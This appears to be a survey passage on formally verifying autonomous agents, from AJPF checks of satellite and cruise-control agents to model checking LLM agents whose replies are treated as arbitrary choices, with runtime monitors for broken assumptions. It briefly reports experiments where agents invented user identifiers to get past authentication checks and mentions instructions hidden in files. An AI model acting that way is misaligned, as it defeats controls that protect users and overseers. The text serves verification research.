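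With k independent percepts, there are 2ᵏ subsets. A simple cruise control agent with four percepts has 16, and a version that also changes lanes has seven percepts and 128 subsets. One of their satellite agents could perceive that it was close to any of eight positions, that it had a plan for reaching any of them, and that any of three thrusters was broken. These 19 percepts alone have 524,288 subsets, even without the percepts about fuel lines. Dennis and colleagues therefore supplied only some of them in each check:

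| Percepts supplied | Subsets after each action | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the middle position; has a plan for reaching it | 4 | 33 | 10 seconds |
| The same, plus a break in thruster x and the fuel line it uses | 16 | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| The same, but with breaks and fuel lines for all three thrusters | 256 | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |

The formulas differ between the rows, so the percepts do not account for all the growth. The formula in the middle row means that the satellite eventually holds its position if, among other things, every repair works. Dennis and colleagues wanted to check it with breaks in all three thrusters, but the automaton for the longer formula became too large.

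These arbitrary percepts exposed mistakes that testing had missed. The team had tested the satellite program in simulation, with a "gremlin" agent that caused hardware failures, and on physical test satellites that people pushed off course. AJPF then found cases for which the program had no suitable plan. In one, the satellite had already aborted a manoeuvre when it learned that a thruster had just broken. In another, the agent had repaired a thruster and then received a report that it was broken again. The developers added plans for these cases.

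Arbitrary percepts also make many useful properties false. A satellite cannot reach its position if its navigation software never supplies a plan. Instead of removing such runs from the environment model, Dennis and colleagues write the assumption into the formula:

(G (asks for a plan → F has a plan) ∧ G (carries out a plan → F in position)) → F holding position

The assumptions are then part of the result, where an engineer or a regulator can see them. For example, Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to show that if a search-and-rescue robot never believes it has seen a person, it eventually believes it has visited every square of a three-by-three grid. To prove that the robot actually finds the person, they had to assume that its sensors and motors work and that the person stays still, because someone who moved could always be in a different square.

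The environment model still contains an assumption about timing. In the satellite model, percepts change only when the agent acts, because reasoning is assumed to take no time. The check therefore does not cover changes that occur while the agent is choosing a plan.

The check also takes the meaning of each percept for granted. For the cruise control, other researchers had already used the theorem prover KeYmaera to prove that a formula for the safe distance prevents collisions. Dennis and colleagues used AJPF to show that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, these results support a claim about real collisions, provided the software calculates "safe" correctly, which AJPF does not check.

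### Leaving out combinations

With arbitrary percepts, the cruise control must also handle a driver who brakes and accelerates at the same time. Dennis and colleagues point out that this case may be realistic, because a faulty sensor could report it. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems*, measured how much time a check saves by leaving out such cases. They assumed that the driver never uses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe, which reduces the 16 subsets of percepts to 10.

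They checked the same property of the same agent with and without the restrictions. The property is that once the car has believed it is safe, it will always eventually believe either that it is safe or that it is braking.

| Environment | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Any combination of percepts | 4,906 | 32 min 17 s |
| Restricted combinations | 1,677 | 8 min 22 s |

The restrictions cut the time by about three quarters. To show the risk of restricting the environment, Ferrando and colleagues changed the program so that the driver could override the agent, as many people think a driver should be able to. The property was still true in the restricted environment, but it was false with arbitrary percepts, because a driver who kept accelerating in unsafe conditions could prevent the car from braking. When they ran the program in a driving simulator, they could cause a crash by accelerating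 when it was unsafe.

As encoded, the rule about safe acceleration is stronger than it sounds because it does not allow the road to become unsafe while the driver is accelerating. This excludes the ordinary case where the car ahead brakes and the driver needs a moment to react.

An easier notation does not prevent such mistakes. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a language for writing restrictions in near-English. One of the paper's examples requires the car to believe that the driver is accelerating before it can believe it has reached the speed limit. The reason given is that a car has to accelerate to reach the limit. But this agent can accelerate by itself, so the rule leaves out runs in which the cruise control reaches the limit without the driver touching the pedal.

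Some environment models restrict the agent's surroundings far more. In *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017) used AJPF to check a self-driving taxi in a grid where obstacles never move, so the results don't cover a pedestrian who steps into the road. One property they checked was that if a crash is unavoidable, the taxi picks the obstacle that will do the least damage. They state that their aim was to verify the agent's plans, not to evaluate a real-world application.

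### Detecting a broken assumption

A run-time monitor is a program that watches a running system and reports events that break a given rule. Ferrando and colleagues use one to detect when the real environment behaves in ways that the environment model used for checking doesn't allow. They describe the permitted sequences of events in a notation called trace expressions, and generate both AJPF's environment model and the monitor from that description.

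The monitor receives a message whenever the system adds or removes a percept or the agent performs an action, and it tracks which events may come next. Suppose the system adds "safe" and then "driver accelerates". Both are allowed, but "safe" must now stay until the driver stops accelerating. If the system removes "safe" before then, the monitor reports a violation. For the rules in these studies, each event takes a roughly constant amount of work, so the total work grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

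In the simulator, the monitor reported the driver's unsafe acceleration as soon as it happened. During testing, such a report means developers need to revise the assumption and repeat the check. After deployment, the system could hand control to a person or to a simpler fallback system.

As long as the monitor reports nothing, the environment has stayed within the assumptions, so AJPF's result still applies. This requires the environment model and the monitor to follow the same rules, which Ferrando and colleagues had not yet proved in 2018. Their printed formula for generating AJPF's percepts requires exactly one of two conflicting events to occur, while their text rules out only both occurring together. Read literally, the formula leaves four subsets instead of ten, and the driver is always pressing one of the pedals. The monitor would then accept a driver who used neither pedal, a case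 AJPF had never explored.

Some assumptions cannot be monitored. If the satellite assumes that it will eventually receive a plan, waiting can never prove the assumption wrong, because the plan could still arrive later. Adding a deadline makes such an assumption possible to monitor. For example, a platoon monitor could report a vehicle that takes more than 15 seconds to open a gap.

The monitor also checks only what the software reports, so it can't detect a violation if a faulty sensor reports a safe distance. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes a related problem, in which the library that reads a program's inputs may change their format before the program receives them. The paper therefore adds another check before deployment to ensure that an alarm corresponds to a real violation of the assumptions. Such checks can require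 another model. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey, mentions a monitoring approach for robots that use ROS, a common robot software framework. Its developers could not verify the generated code because that "would require a model of ROS itself".

A warning does not make the situation safe, and it may come too late to prevent a crash. The violation that triggers it may also be harmless, since a driver can briefly press both pedals without causing an accident. Ferrando and colleagues leave distinguishing dangerous violations from harmless ones to future work.

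More recent research addresses how to choose assumptions and how to respond when they are violated. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes how to compute the weakest assumption about a neural network's outputs that keeps the rest of the system safe, and then monitor those outputs while the system runs. Because the assumption is no stricter than necessary, it avoids the needless alarms that a hand-written rule can cause. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) uses a monitor as the first step towards automatic recovery. A solver tests each change the robot observes against its assumptions about the environment. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (2025) aims to systematise assumptions for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical machinery.

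## Agents that call a language model: which part of the code can be checked

The satellite and platoon agents chose actions using plans that a programmer had written, so AJPF could run those plans along every path. Many newer agents have no such plans. Instead, an ordinary program sends a task description to a large language model, a neural network trained on text, and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool request, such as a web search or a file deletion, the program runs the tool, adds the result to a transcript and sends the transcript back to get the next reply.

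A checker can explore the ordinary program path by path, but the language model computes its choice of tool from billions of learned numbers, which contain no guards or plans for the checker to follow. In *AgentGuard*, Koohestani (2025) considers exhaustive verification of a modern language model computationally infeasible.

How much of an agent's code can be checked depends on which decisions the programmer leaves to the language model. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) discusses an agent that writes a report from several web pages. If the language model picks the next step each time, the agent may fetch the first page twice, skip the fifth or stop early. If ordinary code loops over the pages and calls the language model only to summarise each one, a checker can prove that the program fetches every page, provided every call returns.

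The ordinary code also has many faults. *When Agents Fail* (Islam, Ayon and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,268 posts and code snippets about bugs in agents that call a language model. *LogicHunter* (2026) reports 40 previously unknown bugs in three agent frameworks, the libraries that developers use to build agents. Thirty-two of the bugs caused no error message, and the largest group, 14 bugs, affected the connections to models and other outside services. Some bugs appear only after a particular reply from the model, so a test that uses a typical reply will miss them. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) draws on reports of such bugs from four widely used projects.

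### No deletion before approval

Suppose an agent works on one file and may delete it only after the user approves. Its program is:

```
approved := false
deleted  := false
repeat:
    reply   := answer of the language model to the transcript
    request := parse(reply)      (read, edit, ask, delete or stop)
    if request = read or edit:              run that tool
    if request = ask and the user agrees:   approved := true
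    if request = delete and approved:       delete the file; deleted := true
    if request = stop:                      end
```

To check this program, a developer replaces the call to the language model and the parser with an arbitrary choice among the five requests, much as the platoon's environment model supplied arbitrary percepts. The user's answer also becomes an arbitrary choice. A state then consists of the request the program is about to carry out and the two flags, so there are at most 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 states.

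The property is G (deleted → approved). Because "approved" never goes back to false, the property means that no deletion comes before approval. The checker starts from five states, one for each request, with both flags false. Approval leads to five more states, and a deletion after approval leads to another five. The remaining five states, in which the file is gone but the user never approved, are unreachable, so the checker confirms the property after searching 15 states. If the programmer had left out "and approved", the checker would return a run whose first request is "delete".

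The transcript grows with every reply, which would normally prevent state matching. This check can leave the transcript out of the comparison because only the language model reads it, and the arbitrary choice has replaced the model. The result therefore covers runs of any length. The number of flags is a bigger problem. With separate flags and separate "ask" and "delete" requests for each of ten files, the maximum number of states rises from 20 to about 24 million.

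### Which replies the proof covers

The arbitrary choice allows every sequence of requests that the real language model could make, so the proof also holds for real runs, even if the model misunderstands the task, follows malicious instructions hidden in a file or is replaced by a newer version. Several recent papers use the same idea. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) treats the language model as an arbitrary function. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) also treats clock times, random numbers and the order of simultaneous proposals as unknowns.

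The proof requires the parser to turn every reply into one of the five requests or reject it without any other effect. If a developer replaces the parser along with the model, the check doesn't cover this requirement. The program must also control all access to the file. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) assumes this too. Its only assumption about the language-model side is that the software running the agent can intercept every tool call before it takes effect. Adding a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands would break the proof, because a shell command can delete the file without a "delete" request. Even the "edit" tool could empty the file, which the formula doesn't count as deletion.

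The flags can hide mistakes too. If the real program handles several files but keeps a single "approved" flag, the agent might delete one file after the user approved deleting another, and the formula would still be true. To find this error, the developer needs flags for at least two files, which raises the limit to 112 states.

A proof of this kind doesn't show whether the agent chooses well. The proof holds even if the agent asks to delete the wrong file, as long as the user agrees. It also doesn't show that the agent finishes, because the arbitrary choice includes a run that requests "read" forever. If the developer made the program stop after 50 replies, they could prove that it always stops, provided every model call and tool call returns, but not that it has done its task by then.

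Experiments suggest this gap matters. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that carry out transactions for customers. Software blocked up to 94% of the unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks. The deletion program would make an equivalent mistake if it set "approved" because a reply contained a claim that the user had agreed. A checker would find this mistake at once if the arbitrary choice of replies included one with such a claim.

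The 5% figure comes from a single study, and blocking does not always make an agent less useful. In another study in the survey, the Agent-C system made the model generate a permitted tool call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5 (2025), compliance with the rules rose from 83.7% to 100%, and the task completion score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Checking workflow graphs and protocols

Some frameworks require developers to lay out an agent as a graph of steps, such as a language model call, a tool or a human review. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from programs in four frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. Developers don't have to write a separate model of the agent, but checking the graph does not run the code inside the steps.

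Their closest counterpart to the deletion rule is a check that every path to a sensitive tool passes through a human review. The checker removes all human steps from the graph and searches from the start. If it can still reach the sensitive tool, it reports the path. This search ignores the values of variables, so it would raise a false alarm on the deletion program, where a "delete" request can reach the deletion step directly but the test of "approved" stops it there. It would also wrongly pass a workflow that always consults the user but deletes the file whatever the answer.

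Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows of 5 to 12 steps. Five had structural defects, including two with dead ends and one that could never reach its exit. Ten had no human step, though some of these tasks arguably didn't need human review. The team wrote the workflows itself and included known mistakes, so these counts can't be used to estimate how common such defects are in practice. On an artificial graph with 5,000 steps, the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds.

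Agentproof can also check rules about the order of events, and the combined graph of workflow and rule never exceeded 24 states in these tests. One of the printed rules is meant to ensure approval of software deployments:

deploy → F approve

This puts the approval after the deployment. Agentproof also counts a violation of such a rule only if a second deployment occurs before the approval, so a workflow that deploys once without approval passes. The rule, like some of the aircraft formulas, does not express the requirement.

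The extraction was accurate on 27 small test programs, except that in LangGraph the tool recognises human steps by their names. A review step without "human" in its name would cause a false alarm. More seriously, the tool could mistake an automatic step called "humanize_text" for a human review and fail to report that the review is missing.

*TraceFix* (2026) uses PlusCal, a language for modelling concurrent programs, to describe the protocol that agents follow to coordinate with one another. It writes each decision by a language model as an either/or choice, such as whether a reviewing agent approves the work or requests revisions. The model checker TLC then tries both options with every possible ordering of the other agents' steps, even if the language model would nearly always approve. TraceFix checks only safety properties, so its proofs also don't establish whether the agents ever finish.

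The survey also covers AgentVerify, which replaces the language model with an arbitrary choice and checks rules about memory, tools and human approval. Dantas and colleagues rate this study at high risk of bias, a category they use for early work with limited evaluations or unmeasured claims. They find that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, whereas a programming task can take hundreds. This limit applies to checks that must follow a long plan in detail. The deletion program avoids it because the same 15 states recur however long the agent works.

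In other studies a language model also writes the formal model. In one, GPT-5 translated plans into Kripke structures and judged whether the plans met their requirements with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.3%, but nobody verified that the structures had the right meaning. This matters because a checker will accept a well-formed model of the wrong system. When an older model, GPT-4o, was tested on writing planning problems in a formal language, its output was well formed 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time. Newer models may do much better.

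Several proposals have no measurements yet. Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik (2025), in *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems*, define 30 properties for a host agent that divides a task among other agents and tools. They leave deriving and checking models of real code to future work. A check might reveal problems in the properties themselves. One property requires the host to answer every user request eventually. Another allows an answer only after every sub-task has started, and a third lets a sub-task start only once those it depends on are complete. If a sub-task fails permanently and other sub-tasks depend on it, the host cannot satisfy all three properties unless a failure counts as completion.

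*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, suggests, as future research, model checking the rule "no external email without approval" while treating the language model's outputs as arbitrary choices. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) also proposes properties to check, such as no execution without authorisation, but gives no results.

### Probabilities estimated from logged runs

Treating the language model's reply as an arbitrary choice assigns no probabilities to the replies, so it can't be used to estimate how often the agent breaks a rule. A developer can estimate that from recorded runs. If each run independently breaks the rule with probability p, the chance of 1,000 runs without a violation is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 0.003, so 1,000 clean runs give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the violation rate. At 10,000 runs a day, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30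 daily violations. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs.

The bound holds only while future runs resemble the recorded ones. A new version of the language model, a different group of users or an attacker who plants instructions in a web page can suddenly change p. The proof for the deletion program would still hold after all of these changes, as long as the surrounding code and tools stayed the same.

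Koohestani's AgentGuard estimates a whole graph from such records. The developer defines the states by hand. The tool logs each transition, calculates its probability from how often it has occurred, and passes the resulting Markov decision process to Storm. A transition that never occurred in the logs doesn't appear in the graph, so if the logs contain no unapproved deletion, Storm may return a probability of zero for one, even though 1,000 runs without an unapproved deletion are compatible with a rate of 0.3%.

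Continuous updating helps when the agent changes, but old records can hide the change. Suppose the old model version completes 1,000 runs without breaking the rule, and the new version then breaks it in each of its first ten runs. A tool that weights all runs equally would estimate a violation rate of only about 1%.

Koohestani demonstrates AgentGuard on RepairAgent, which uses 14 tools to fix software bugs, and proposes using Storm's maximum probability of success to predict whether RepairAgent will find a fix. But in a Markov decision process, that maximum assumes the best choice of action in every state. Suppose RepairAgent picks one tool 75% of the time, which leads to a fix in 20% of cases, and another tool 25% of the time, which leads to a fix in 60%. Its actual chance of success is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 30%, but the maximum is 60%, because it assumes RepairAgent always picks the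 second tool. Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and doesn't report run times, the number of recorded runs or any errors found.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov chain that includes the agent's tendency to choose each action. It estimates the risk of a future violation while the agent is running and can intervene early. According to Dantas and colleagues, it warned of violations in autonomous driving up to 15.84 seconds ahead, with no false alarms, and reduced unsafe behaviour by household agents by 65.37%. These results come from particular tests, and about a third of the unsafe behaviour in the household test remained.

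Combining several probabilities introduces another assumption, about how the errors are correlated. Suppose two filters each miss 1% of personal data, and a leak occurs only if both miss the same item. The probability of a leak is 0.01% if their mistakes are independent, but 1% if both filters miss the same items. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates upper bounds that hold whatever the correlation. The bounds still depend on the error rate assumed for each filter.

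### Including the language model in the check

For small tasks, a checker can query the language model itself instead of replacing it with an arbitrary choice of action. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tool that turns each state into a prompt, sends it to the language model and parses the reply into an action. The tool follows only the actions the language model selects, and the model checker Storm then checks the resulting graph. Unlike arbitrary choice, this method can show whether a particular language model reaches its goal.

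The method requires the model's choice of action to depend only on the current state. If the deletion agent received only its two flags in each prompt, there would be at most four prompts to try. With the full transcript, nearly every prompt would be new, and the graph might never be complete. The result also applies only to the model version and prompt wording used in the check. If the model's replies to the same prompt vary, it could later take an action that did not occur during the check.
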